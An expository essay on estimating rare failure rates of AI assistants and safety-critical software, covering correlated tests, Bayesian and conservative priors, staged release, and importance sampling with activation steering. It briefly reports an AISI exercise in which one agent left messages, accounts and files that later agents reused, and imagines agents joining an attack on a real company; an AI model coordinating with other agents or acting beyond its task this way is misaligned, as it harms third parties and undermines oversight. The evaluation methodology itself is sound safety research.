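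Repeated samples from one prompt are an extreme kind of group. If a tester collects 3,000 harmless answers to a single prompt, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1 in 1,000 on that prompt's failure probability per query. However, the failure rate is an average over all the prompts users send, and the tester has tried only one. Sampling ten answers to each of 300 prompts is better, but if the risk differs greatly between prompts, the test is still much closer to 300 trials than to 3,000.

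A result in Anthropic's 2023 report on its Claude 2 model is hard to interpret for this reason. The company sampled five answers to each of 328 prompts, and for four prompts (1.2%, with an interval of 0.33% to 3.09%) the model gave at least one answer that scored as more harmful than a standard refusal. But users receive individual answers, and Kaur points out that nobody can calculate the rate per answer, because the report doesn't state how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful. The report does say that about half of the samples for one of the four prompts were harmful, which suggests strong correlation within that prompt.

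Software can also fail in clusters because of what happened earlier in the same session. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* describes three ways this happens in conventional systems. A sequence of inputs can enter a region where the software fails and stay there. A first failure can corrupt the software's internal state and make the next one more likely. Conditions can also become steadily more difficult, as when an aircraft flies into a storm. An AI agent that misreads its task early in a long run might fail similarly, because every later step builds on the mistake. This is a good reason to count the whole run, rather than each step, as one trial.

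Agents can also influence one another across runs. In AISI's exercise, one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing the accounts and files it had set up. Later agents found and used them. AISI says the 19 actions came mainly from a single sustained line of activity. The uncertainty range is therefore probably wider than the 4% to 15% given by the Clopper-Pearson method, which assumes independent runs.

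The effect grows with the size of the group. Suppose a tester runs 1,000 agents at once on a security exercise, and 600 of them join an attack on a real company. If the agents acted independently, the tester could estimate the chance that an agent joins such an attack at 60%, give or take about three percentage points. But if the agents can read one another's messages, one agent's decision to attack may lead many others to join. Even a correlation of 0.1 between agents' decisions gives a design effect of about 101, so the whole group provides only as much information as roughly ten independent agents.

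That may still be too generous. If one agent's plan persuaded the others, the attack is a single failure with 600 participants, and the whole exercise counts as one observation. The next exercise could then easily have no attackers, or 1,000. To estimate how often such a group fails, the tester would have to repeat the exercise many times, using groups that have no contact with one another.

### Fixing a fault and testing again

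Suppose the assistant gives a harmful answer in the 2,000th test conversation. The developer retrains it, and it passes the remaining 1,000. It would be wrong to report 2,999 passes or apply the rule of three to them, because the first 1,999 belong to the old model. The retraining may have changed the answers to many other questions, sometimes for the worse. Without a good argument that it affected only the fault, the new model has 1,000 passes, and the upper bound on its failure rate is 3 in 1,000.

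Retesting on the original prompts doesn't help much, because the developer has seen which of them caused failures and adjusted the model in response. They no longer represent prompts that are new to the model, so the new test needs a freshly drawn sample.

Starting again with fresh prompts can also mislead if the developer keeps going until a test shows no failures. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000 and none of the repairs changes it, each test of 3,000 conversations still has a 5% chance of showing no failures. Over 14 rounds, the chance of at least one such test is 51%. A developer who publishes only the last round would report 95% confidence in a bound of about 1 in 1,000, which would be false if the true rate were slightly higher. The report therefore has to include the earlier rounds.

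Alternatively, the developer can leave the model unchanged and keep the failure in the count. The developer then needs about 4,740 conversations with at most one failure, instead of 3,000 with none, to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. The developer has to choose this plan before the test begins. If the developer aims for 3,000 clean conversations and extends the test only after seeing a failure, a model with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 has two ways to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5% to nearly 8%.

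Engineers once hoped that the history of repairs could replace some of this testing. If each repair made the next failure rarer, they could fit a trend to the record and extrapolate it to the final version. In 1993 Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, tried this with published data on six programs. In one program, the failure rate per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to repair 23 faults to reach the reliability a flight-control system might need. But the program fails less often after each repair, so each fault takes longer to find, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years of operation.

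### Failure rates beyond the reach of testing

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, wrote about systems such as aircraft controls, for which engineers might require a failure probability of one in a billion during a ten-hour flight. That is about one failure in ten billion hours. A single copy would run for more than a million years, on average, before failing, and 10,000 copies running in parallel would take 114 years to produce one failure. Showing with 95% confidence that the system meets the requirement would take three times as long, even if no copy failed.

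They also examined whether engineers could avoid such long tests by combining several less reliable programs, which requires the programs to fail independently. Suppose three teams write the same program separately, and the system fails only if at least two versions give wrong answers at once. If each version fails once in a million runs and the errors are independent, the system fails about three times in a trillion runs. Engineers could then test each version to demonstrate its rate of one in a million, and calculate the system's much lower rate instead of testing for it. But in an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, with 27 versions of a program and a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence predicts.

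A test of ordinary length may not reveal that parts of a system tend to fail together. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in ten million. Someone could test them for 100 years, probably without seeing a joint failure, and then assume independence and calculate that the system is several hundred times more reliable than it is. For the same reason, someone testing an AI model with a separate filter has to test the two together.

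Ashmore (2014) is less pessimistic. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, he argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all, and that ignoring the cases where it works means missing chances to reduce risk. Butler and Finelli's own calculations are consistent with this. A system that receives one input a day, and that engineers can test at ten inputs a second, would need only 1.3 years of testing to reach the same target. Flight controls receive ten or more inputs a second in normal use, so engineers can't speed up their testing this way.

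In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, which the cars would have to drive without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths, which would take the same fleet 8.8 billion miles and 400 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies couldn't prove such cars safe by test-driving alone before selling them.

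The required distance depends strongly on the kind of harm. Human drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so bounding the injury rate at that level takes only about four million miles. The distance also depends on the confidence level. Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence for vehicle components. At that level, the 275 million miles would fall to 64 million.

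Between 2009 and 2015, Google's cars drove about 1.3 million miles by themselves, with trained drivers ready to take over, and were in 11 crashes, none of them fatal. The upper bound on their death rate was about 230 per 100 million miles, more than 200 times the human rate. Four of the crashes were serious enough to require an official report. The Clopper-Pearson interval for the rate of such crashes is roughly 80 to 790 per 100 million miles. The human rate, 190 per 100 million miles, falls inside that interval, so this record couldn't show whether the cars crashed more or less often than people. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) reports that Waymo, the successor to Google's car project, had passed 20 million miles by 2020. Even with no deaths in those miles, the upper bound would have been about 14 times the human rate.

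A larger fleet would shorten the wait. On Kalra and Paddock's assumptions about speed and hours, 2,500 cars would cover 275 million miles in six months. But a company with that many cars has probably started carrying passengers, so the public bears the risk while the evidence accumulates. Zhao and colleagues also point out that a constant failure rate makes sense for a finished car in unchanging conditions, but companies update their cars during testing and move them to new places. If a monthly software update restarted the count, about 15,000 cars would be needed to drive 275 million miles without a death before the next update. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the rate may stay roughly constant if a simple safety system, separate from the learning software, can always bring the car to a stop. Engineers would need separate evidence that the safety system can do this.

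These calculations are idealised, but they can still show that a claim is excessive. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a mailing list for safety engineers, a researcher who had revisited Kalra and Paddock's problem defended them by arguing that if the evidence would be too weak even with nothing changing and every mile relevant, it is certainly too weak in practice. The researcher added that people still claim great levels of safety from seriously inadequate amounts of evidence.

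A chatbot is easier to test than a car, because a developer can run thousands of conversations at once and no one is hurt if a test goes wrong. Showing with 95% confidence that a chatbot fails less than once in a million conversations takes three million conversations without a failure. At a million conversations a day, that is only three days of normal use, though someone has to judge every conversation accurately. Showing that it fails less than once in a billion takes three billion, or more than eight years at the same rate of use, and the developer would have replaced the model many times by then.

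## Combining test results with prior knowledge

A developer who can't wait years to collect billions of conversations without a failure may have other evidence that an assistant rarely fails. For example, engineers may have checked its safety filter separately, or an earlier version may have a good record. The zero-failure bound doesn't include this evidence. An assessor can include it by stating a prior over the failure rate before the test and updating it with the results. After a test without failures, however, the estimated failure rate can depend more on the prior than on the test.

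### Laplace's rule of succession

The simplest prior is the uniform one, which treats all failure rates between 0 and 1 as equally likely. A system with failure rate p passes n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so after n passes the posterior density is proportional to (1 − p)ⁿ. Scaling it to add up to 1 gives (n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ. The probability that the next trial fails is the average of p over this distribution:

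∫₀¹ p (n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 2)

This is Laplace's rule of succession. If k of the n trials fail, the result is (k + 1)/(n + 2).

The rule can also be derived without calculus by treating p as a random point on a line from 0 to 1, and each trial as another random point that counts as a failure if it lands to the left of p. With n past trials and one future trial, there are n + 2 points, and every order is equally likely. The past trials all pass if p is to the left of them all, which has probability 1/(n + 1). The past trials all pass and the next one fails if the next trial's point is leftmost and p is second, which has probability 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)). Dividing the second probability by the first gives 1/(n + 2), the probability that the next trial fails given that the past trials all passed.

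For the assistant that passed 3,000 test conversations, the rule gives a failure probability of 1 in 3,002, or about 333 expected failures a day at one million conversations. The assessor would be 95% sure that the failure rate is below 0.10%, which is almost exactly what the rule of three gives. Zhao and colleagues found the same agreement for self-driving cars. The number of miles a company must drive without a death differs by only one mile between a uniform prior and Kalra and Paddock's method. But the uniform prior gives a degree of belief, whereas Kalra and Paddock's method gives a confidence level for a procedure.

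### One clean test, four priors

Another common choice is Jeffreys's prior, named after the statistician Harold Jeffreys. Its density is proportional to 1/√(p(1 − p)), so it gives rates near 0 and 1 more weight than the uniform prior does. Jeffreys derived it from a rule that leads to the same conclusions whether the assessor works with p, log p or 1/p, which avoids the problem of the cube factory. But the rule gives a different prior if the tester plans to run trials until the first failure instead of a fixed number of trials.

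The table compares the two with log-uniform priors that have different lower limits.

| Prior | Expected failure rate after 3,000 passes | 95% upper bound | Chance that the next 3,000 also pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1 in 3,002 | 0.10% | 50% |
| Jeffreys | 1 in 6,002 | 0.064% | 71% |
| Log-uniform, down to 1 in a million | 1 in 16,000 | 0.030% | 87% |
| Log-uniform, down to 1 in a billion | 1 in 36,000 | 0.015% | 94% |

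The four priors give expected rates that differ by a factor of 12 from the same test. If ten of the 3,000 conversations had failed, all four would give an expected rate between 0.33% and 0.37%.

One can see why by treating the prior as an imaginary sample, as Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments*, do. The uniform prior is equivalent to two imaginary trials, one of which failed, and Jeffreys's prior to one imaginary trial that half failed. The expected failure rate is then

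(imaginary failures + real failures) / (imaginary trials + real trials)

When testing has produced no failures, the numerator of the estimated failure rate consists entirely of imaginary failures supplied by the prior. Zhao, Robu and colleagues argue that mathematically convenient priors are acceptable only when there are enough data to outweigh them. There are never enough data on catastrophic robot failures, because developers normally redesign a robot after such a failure, which makes the earlier data obsolete.

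### Counting by days or by conversations

The choice of what counts as one trial also affects the result, especially when the record is short. Suppose an office plans to hold 100 conversations a day with a new assistant. Before any use, if each day is a trial, the rule of succession with n = 0 gives a 1/2 chance of a failure on the first day. If each conversation is a trial, averaging (1 − p)¹⁰⁰ over the uniform prior gives a 1/101 chance that all 100 pass, and so a 100/101 chance of at least one failure that day.

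| Clean days so far | Chance of a failure the next day, counting by days | Counting by conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 99% |
| 1 | 33% | 50% |
| 7 | 11% | 12% |
| 30 | 3.1% | 3.2% |

After d clean days, the estimated chance of a failure the next day is 1/(d + 2) when counting by days and almost exactly 1/(d + 1) when counting by conversations. Changing the unit therefore has about the same effect as adding or removing one day of experience, which is large on the first day but negligible after a month. The shape of the prior still matters even then. Jeffreys's prior over conversations gives a 1.6% chance of a failure on day 31, about half the figure in the table.

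### Even odds of another clean run

*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) considers what an assessor can conclude when a program has run without failure since its last repair. Its best-known result is that an assessor who started with almost no prior knowledge has only a 50% chance of seeing the program run for as long again without failure.

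The uniform prior gives the same result. After n passes, the chance that the next m trials all pass is

(n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

which is about 1/2 when m equals n. An assistant with 3,000 clean test conversations therefore has a 50% chance of getting through the next 3,000, which takes about four minutes at one million conversations a day. Its chance of a first day without a failure is 0.3%. For a 99% chance of one clean day, the assessor would need to have seen about 99 clean days already.

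Jones (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, replied to a safety engineer who had called the even-odds result a useful rule of thumb. The rule is a useful warning against reading too much into a short clean run, but it depends on starting with almost no prior knowledge. With the other priors in the earlier table, the chance of a second clean run is between 71% and 94%.

Littlewood and Strigini also measured the slowdown in improvement that Butler and Finelli found when engineers repair faults one by one. After 40 failures in tests of a command-and-control system, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. After 130 failures, the ratio was 70. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so later repairs improve the program less.

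### The worst prior that fits what the assessor knows

An assessor can rarely justify a complete prior distribution over failure rates, but can much more easily defend one or two statements, such as "I am 90% sure that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000". Infinitely many priors are consistent with that statement. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced a method now known as conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor considers all of these priors and reports the least favourable result.

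Suppose an assessor believes with probability θ that p is at most ε, and wants to claim that p is at most some higher bound, b. After n passes, the least favourable prior follows from three steps:

1. The probability θ must lie somewhere between 0 and ε. It supports the claim least if it all lies at ε, because a system with that rate is less likely to pass the test than one with a lower rate.
2. The remaining probability, 1 − θ, could lie anywhere above ε. Any part of it at or below b would support the claim, so in the worst case it all lies above b.
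3. Of the rates above b, the ones just above it are the most likely to survive the test, so the worst case puts all of the remaining probability there.

The assessor's belief that p is at most b is therefore at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

Suppose a tester is 90% confident before testing that the failure rate p is at most 1 in 10,000, and wants to know whether it is at most 1 in 1,000. A system with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 74% chance of completing 3,000 conversations without a failure, while one with a rate just above 1 in 1,000 has a 5% chance. If the test finds no failures, the tester's confidence that p is at most 1 in 1,000 should be at least about 99.3%, whatever the rest of the prior looks like.

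The same test is almost useless for a stricter claim. Suppose the assessor is 90% sure that p is at most 1 in a million and wants to claim that it is at most 1 in 100,000. A system would pass the test with probability 99.7% if its failure rate were 1 in a million and 97.0% if it were 1 in 100,000, so a clean result raises the guaranteed belief only from 90% to 90.2%. Reaching 95% would take about 83,000 clean conversations, far fewer than the 300,000 required by the rule of three. No amount of clean testing can guarantee any belief in a bound below 1 in a million, because the assessor's statement is compatible with a rate of exactly 1 in a million.

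Zhao and colleagues warn that the worst-case prior for one question may be far too optimistic for another. Suppose the assessor who is 90% sure that the failure rate is at most 1 in a million wants to know how many failures to expect per day. The worst-case prior for the claim that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 puts the remaining 10% of the probability just above 1 in 100,000, and after the clean test it gives about two failures a day. The worst-case prior for the expected number of failures puts that 10% near 1 in 2,900 and gives 14 a day, so reusing the first prior would understate the worst case by a factor of seven.

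### Self-driving cars with and without deaths

Zhao and colleagues applied the method to Kalra and Paddock's problem of showing with 95% confidence that self-driving cars kill no more people per mile than human drivers. They assumed that the manufacturer aims to make its cars 100 times safer than human drivers. An assessor who is 90% sure before road testing that the manufacturer has succeeded needs 69 million miles without a death, compared with Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. An assessor who is only 10% sure needs 476 million miles without a death.

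Zhao and colleagues suggest that the 90% could come from conventional checks of the car's separate safety system. The assessor would start from the share of similar systems, checked in a similar way, that turned out to have no safety faults.

Conservative inference requires a great many miles once failures occur. In another example, the cars have killed 43 people, and the company claims that their death rate is at least 20% below the human one. Supporting that claim takes a total of 6.4 billion miles under the uniform prior and 6.3 billion under Jeffreys's prior, with no deaths beyond those 43. Conservative inference, still starting from 90% belief in the 100-fold improvement, requires 79 billion.

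The reason is that failures change where the worst prior puts the 90%. Without failures, it lies at the highest rate the assessor's statement allows. After 43 deaths, it lies at the lowest possible rate, which Zhao and colleagues set at one death per 10¹⁵ miles. Cars that safe would almost certainly not have killed 43 people, so putting the 90% there makes the deaths count overwhelmingly against the possibility the assessor thought most likely. If the assessor could justify a minimum rate of one death per trillion miles instead, the requirement would fall to about 45 billion miles. It seems odd that a minimum with so little to do with the cars' actual performance makes such a difference.

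The effect is just as strong for the assistant. Suppose that one of the 3,000 conversations fails, and that the assessor was 90% sure beforehand that the failure rate was below 1 in 10,000 and certain that it was above 1 in a billion. The guaranteed belief that the rate is at most 1 in 1,000 is then only 0.02%, compared with 80% under a uniform prior. If the assessor can be more specific and place 80 of those 90 percentage points between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, the guaranteed belief rises to 14%.

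*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* examines what an assessor can guarantee about the probability that future trials will all pass. If the assessor divides the possible failure rates into only two ranges, one starting at zero, a single failure reduces the guaranteed probability to zero, however many trials have passed. To avoid this, the assessor needs at least three ranges and good evidence that the software is very reliable but not perfect.

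Even without failures, an assessor who specifies the prior only partly needs many more trials to support the same claim. Under a uniform prior, 4,602 clean trials give a 99% chance that the next 46 will pass. If the assessor keeps only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three ranges of the failure rate, and assumes the worst within each, the same claim takes between 39,000 and 47,000 clean trials, depending on where the ranges meet. The difference comes entirely from how the uniform prior spreads probability within the ranges. As the assessor specifies more and narrower ranges, the number of trials needed approaches 4,602.

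### Failures of unknown type

An assessor may know how many failures occurred but not what kind they were. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study this problem for a monitor in a self-driving car that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. Separating the two types of failure in the assessor's calculation makes no difference if there are no failures to classify.

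After one failure, the amount of further testing needed can depend enormously on whether the assessor considers the type of failure and how they set minimum failure rates. Suppose a monitor has made about 900 billion correct decisions and then fails once. An assessor who counts only total failures needs roughly ten billion further correct decisions to regain 95% confidence in the earlier claim about the monitor's failure rate. An assessor who knows the type of failure, and sets a tiny minimum rate for each type, needs about ten trillion. If that assessor sets a minimum only for the total rate, no number of further correct decisions is enough, because as far as the assessor knows, a good monitor might never make this kind of mistake, and a single one can then rule out that the monitor is good.

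A calculation that looks cautious can therefore be too optimistic if it leaves out detail. The same could happen with an assistant's log that records one harmful conversation but not whether it involved dangerous instructions or a leak of private data. Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the result for every combination of failure types that the log allows and using the lowest result.

### When a longer clean record lowers confidence

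All these calculations treat trials as independent once the failure rate is fixed. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* allows for doubt about independence with a model in which the chance of failure depends on whether the previous trial failed. If the assessor gives any probability to failures clustering, a long enough run of trials without failure lowers the guaranteed belief that the system is reliable.

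An example with partly invented numbers shows how. Suppose an assessor wants to claim a failure rate of at most 1 in 10,000 and considers three possibilities before the test:

- With probability 75%, the rate is 1 in 100,000 and trials are independent.
- With probability 20%, the rate is just above 1 in 10,000 and trials are independent.
- With probability 5%, the rate is just above 1 in 10,000 but the trials are completely linked, so that a test either passes throughout or fails throughout.

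Belief in the claim rises from 75% to 85% after 10,000 trials without a failure and to 90% after 30,000, then falls to 85% after 100,000 and 43% after 300,000. It falls because even a good system with independent trials has only a 5% chance of passing all 300,000, while the linked system is almost certain to pass. A clean record that long is therefore evidence against the explanation the assessor had hoped to confirm. In practice, the test cases may all have been easy, or the judge may have missed the failures.

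The decline doesn't occur if the software might have no faults at all, since a perfect system would also produce an endless run of successes. The paper's example is a nuclear reactor's protection system that an assessor is 70% sure is free of faults. Belief in its reliability keeps rising but levels off at 87.5% if the assessor puts the chance of clustered failures at 10%. The paper does not extend this assumption to self-driving cars, because their software relies on imperfect machine learning, and the assumption would be at least as hard to defend for a chatbot. In such cases, a few isolated failures can help, because they are evidence that the trials are not completely linked. With enough later successes, belief in the claim can then approach certainty.

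### Evidence from an earlier version

A developer may be fairly sure that a new version is no worse than the old one, which has passed many trials. Zhao and colleagues show that if the assessor is certain of this, every failure-free trial of the old version counts as a failure-free trial of the new one. In their example, 69 million failure-free miles by the old car support the claim for the new car without further driving.

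A little doubt considerably increases the driving required. If the assessor is 99% sure that the new car is no worse, it has to drive another 19 million miles without a death. At 80%, it needs about 170 million, more than twice the 69 million that the old car needed with no previous record. This is because the assessor starts from a weaker belief, only 80% sure that the new car is no worse than the old one, compared with 90% sure that the old car had met its safety target. Zhao and colleagues think it may be unwise to discard the old record for this reason, but they suggest comparing the results with and without it.

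A longer failure-free record for the old version can even reduce the guaranteed belief in the new one. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that the old assistant fails at most once in 10,000 conversations, and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. If the old assistant passes 3,000 conversations, the assessor can be at least 85% sure that the new one fails at most once in 1,000. This guaranteed figure drops to 75% after 10,000 passes and to 5% after 50,000. Even at a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, 50,000 passes in a row would be very unlikely, so they suggest that the old assistant almost never failed. The assessor's two statements allow all the doubt about the new version to fall in that case, and the worst prior puts it there. If the assessor has evidence that the update's chance of doing harm did not depend on how good the old version was, they could add this as a third statement and avoid most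 of the decline.

### Releasing in stages

A staged release limits the harm while evidence accumulates. If a developer offers the assistant to 1% of users, the assistant has 10,000 conversations a day instead of a million. A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would then cause about ten failures on the first day instead of 1,000, and the developer would almost certainly see at least one if someone checked every conversation. At 1 in 10,000, the developer would need three days for a 95% chance of seeing a failure, and at 1 in a million, it would need 300 days.

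Salako and Muhammad describe a method that Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini published in 2022 to quantify bootstrapping for self-driving cars. Before each stage, the developer uses conservative inference to calculate a lower limit on the probability that a set amount of further use will be failure-free. The developer expands use as operation without failures raises that limit.

Prior knowledge can greatly change what an assessor predicts from the same test result. After 3,000 clean conversations, an assessor who started from near-ignorance can put the chance that the next 3,000 will also be clean at about 50%. An assessor who was 90% sure before the test that the failure rate was at most 1 in a million can put it at 97% or more. The 97% figure assumes the worst case for the other 10%, which is a failure rate near 1 in 4,200. At that rate, a system could fairly easily pass the first test but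 would have a serious risk of failing in the next 3,000 conversations.

This advantage shrinks as the stages grow. After 100,000 clean conversations, the chance that the next 100,000 will be clean is guaranteed to be at least 88%. After a million clean conversations, the guarantee for the next million falls to 36%. Even an assistant that fails on average once in a million conversations would probably fail during a stage that long. Salako and Muhammad restrict their results to periods between significant updates.

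In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a review of their earlier work, Littlewood and Strigini suggest that some systems could face less strict requirements early in their working life. They regard this as a social and political decision about acceptable risk, which engineers should not disguise by overstating the technical evidence. For a chatbot, someone would have to decide how many harmful conversations are acceptable among the first 1% of users.

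### Is the prior doing the work?

When 3,000 clean conversations raise an assessor's belief from 90% to 90.2%, nearly all of the final figure comes from the prior. A critic can fairly object that a developer could reach almost any conclusion by choosing a confident enough prior. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* acknowledges that demonstrating very high reliability requires statements that partly specify the prior and strongly influence the result. Using the worst prior that fits these statements protects against hidden assumptions about the prior's shape, but the result can still be wrong if one of the statements is false.

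One defence of using a prior is that the calculation shows how the result depends on it. In a June 2025 workshop talk, Strigini (2025) argued that a formal probabilistic argument can expose an outlandish claim and show what evidence it lacks, though the claim usually has to become more modest. Littlewood and Strigini similarly consider it a benefit if the argument shows that there are limited grounds for confidence before release. An assessor who avoids stating a prior still has to decide what to believe about the system, but others cannot check the reasoning.

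One can also solve the formula for the prior belief that a claim needs. Suppose the developer wants to be 95% sure of a claim after 3,000 conversations without a failure. To claim a failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000, it is enough to have been 56% sure beforehand that the rate was at most 1 in 10,000. To claim at most 1 in 100,000, the developer must already have been 94.9% sure that the rate was at most 1 in a million.

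This answers the objection that the prior is hidden, but someone still has to justify the 94.9%. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that engineers had collected little evidence on how well recommended development practices work, even for conventional software. For language models, an assessor would need to know how often models that passed similar checks later proved as safe as their developers had believed. Without such a record, a developer who wants to claim a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 needs many more trials or a test that finds rare failures more efficiently than ordinary sampling.

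## Estimating failures too rare to sample directly

When failures are rare, almost every ordinary trial passes, and each pass adds very little information. A tester who runs n independent trials and divides the number of failures by n gets an estimate of the failure rate p with a relative standard error of

√((1 − p) / np)

When the failure probability p is small, the relative standard error of an estimate from direct sampling is about one divided by the square root of the expected number of failures, so reducing it to 10% takes about 100 failures. That requires about a million trials if p is 1 in 10,000 and 100 million if p is 1 in a million.

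Testers can reduce the amount of testing needed by making failures more common in the test and correcting the estimate for that change. They can also infer the failure rate from a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while producing an output.

### Importance sampling

Suppose a developer has an altered version of an assistant that gives harmful answers much more often than the original. The tester samples answers from the altered version and gives each harmful answer x the weight

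w(x) = P_original(x) / P_altered(x)

where the two probabilities are the chances that the original and the altered version would write exactly that answer. If h(x) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for any other, the estimate from n samples is

p ≈ (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) h(xᵢ)

If the altered version gives a particular harmful answer 2,000 times as often as the original, counting each occurrence in the test as 1/2,000 of a failure corrects for the excess.

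In a simple case, the altered version fails 20% of the time and every failure has a weight of 0.0005. The original's failure rate is then 0.2 × 0.0005, or 1 in 10,000. In 400 trials, the altered version will fail about 80 times, give or take eight, so the estimate has an error of about 10%. Ordinary sampling would need a million trials for the same precision.

Real weights vary, and a few large ones can dominate the estimate. The weight of a written answer is a product with one factor for each word, so small differences between the two versions compound. If the original is 1% more likely than the other version to produce each word of a 500-word answer, it is about 145 times as likely to produce the whole answer.

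The ideal altered version would produce only failures, in the same proportions as the original does. Every sample would then have a weight of p, so one sample would be enough to find p. Building that version would require already knowing the original's failures, but the closer a developer gets to it, the fewer samples the test needs.

### Failures that the altered version misses

Importance sampling can give a badly wrong estimate if the altered version fails in different ways from the original. Suppose the original fails in two ways, giving dangerous instructions and leaking private data, each in 1 answer in 20,000. The altered version gives dangerous instructions in 20% of its answers but leaks data in only 1 in 100,000.

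A test of 400 samples has a 0.4% chance of including a leak. If it doesn't, the estimate is about 1 in 20,000, which is half the true rate, yet the error calculated from the samples is only 10%. If it does, the leaked answer has a weight of 5 and raises the estimate to about 125 times the true rate. The estimates average out to the true rate over a huge number of such tests, but that doesn't much help a developer who runs only one.

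Statisticians limit the weights with a defensive mixture, which draws a fixed share of the samples from the original distribution. If the share is half, no weight can exceed 2. In the earlier case with equal weights, this raises the number of samples needed from 400 to about 900, because the half drawn from the original distribution contains hardly any failures. But the mixture would probably still miss the leaks, since even 900 samples would have only about a 3% chance of including one.

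### Steering a language model towards failure

Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate the probability of failure on each of the 313 harmful requests described earlier. All five models they tested gave harmful answers to many more of the requests when they drew 10,000 samples per request.

| Model | Requests whose most likely answer was harmful | Requests with a harmful answer in 10,000 samples |
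|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Drawing that many samples for every request takes a lot of compute, so they created an altered version of each model that was less likely to refuse. They did this by activation steering, which shifts a model's activations in a chosen direction while it runs. Stronger steering produces harmful answers more often, but more of those answers are ones the original model would almost never write, and these add little to the estimate.

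They kept the altered version close to the original in two ways. They blended the two versions' word probabilities, and they let the altered version begin an answer and the original finish it, so that every word after the switch contributes a factor of 1 to the weight. They chose the steering strength, the blend and the switching point by trying combinations on a tenth of the requests.

With 1,000 samples per request, the estimates mostly agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples. Overall, importance sampling matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. In tests of how often two of the models flattered users or made up facts in reply to innocent questions, the savings were also larger for rarer behaviour.

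The comparison leaves out every request for which the 10,000 ordinary samples contained no harmful answer. For those requests, the samples show only that the chance of a harmful answer is probably below 3 in 10,000. The method's estimates go as low as 5 in a trillion, and nobody has checked whether estimates that small are right. If the steered model misses some of the original model's harmful answers, the error would be hardest to notice on the requests left out.

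Angell and colleagues also had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without any tricks to get round the safeguards. The rewording often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, the estimate was about 1 in a million for the original wording and 19% for the worst of the 25 others. If users chose all 26 wordings equally often and only that one was risky, the average would be 0.7%, about 8,000 times the original estimate. Ordinary sampling confirmed that the wordings with the highest estimates quickly produced harmful answers. Even a precise estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to how the model handles the same question from other users. The paper then uses such estimates in extreme-value forecasts of how risky the worst of many new requests will be.

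### Choosing risky inputs

A tester can apply the same formula to inputs by testing risky ones more often than users would send them, and weighting the failures to compensate. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, used this method to measure reliability at the level of "five nines", or 99.999% accuracy, on problems that language models almost always get right. They generated about 100,000 versions of each of nine school maths problems by changing the names and numbers. They asked a model the same question several times and counted a failure if the majority answer was wrong. Wrong answers to maths problems aren't harm, but estimating how often they occur poses the same statistical problem.

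The failures were highly concentrated. On one template, about 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, occurred when one fraction was 2/7. On another, 86% of the failures of a small Qwen model occurred when one blank contained the number 1, which led the model to convert units unnecessarily.

To find such patterns, Kim and colleagues used the cross-entropy method:

1. Draw problems at random, with all values equally likely, and run the model on them.
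2. Note which names and numbers appear in the failures.
3. Make those values somewhat more likely, draw new problems and repeat, ten rounds in all.
4. Use the final mix of problems for importance sampling, keeping a share of ordinary problems as a defensive mixture.

For one combination of model and template, this method needed 156 times fewer trials than ordinary sampling to reach the same precision. For the other combinations, the reduction never exceeded a factor of about 17 and was often below five. It was smallest where failures were common and spread out. The method also worked better when each majority vote included more answers, because voting removes random errors and leaves the mistakes that a model makes consistently.

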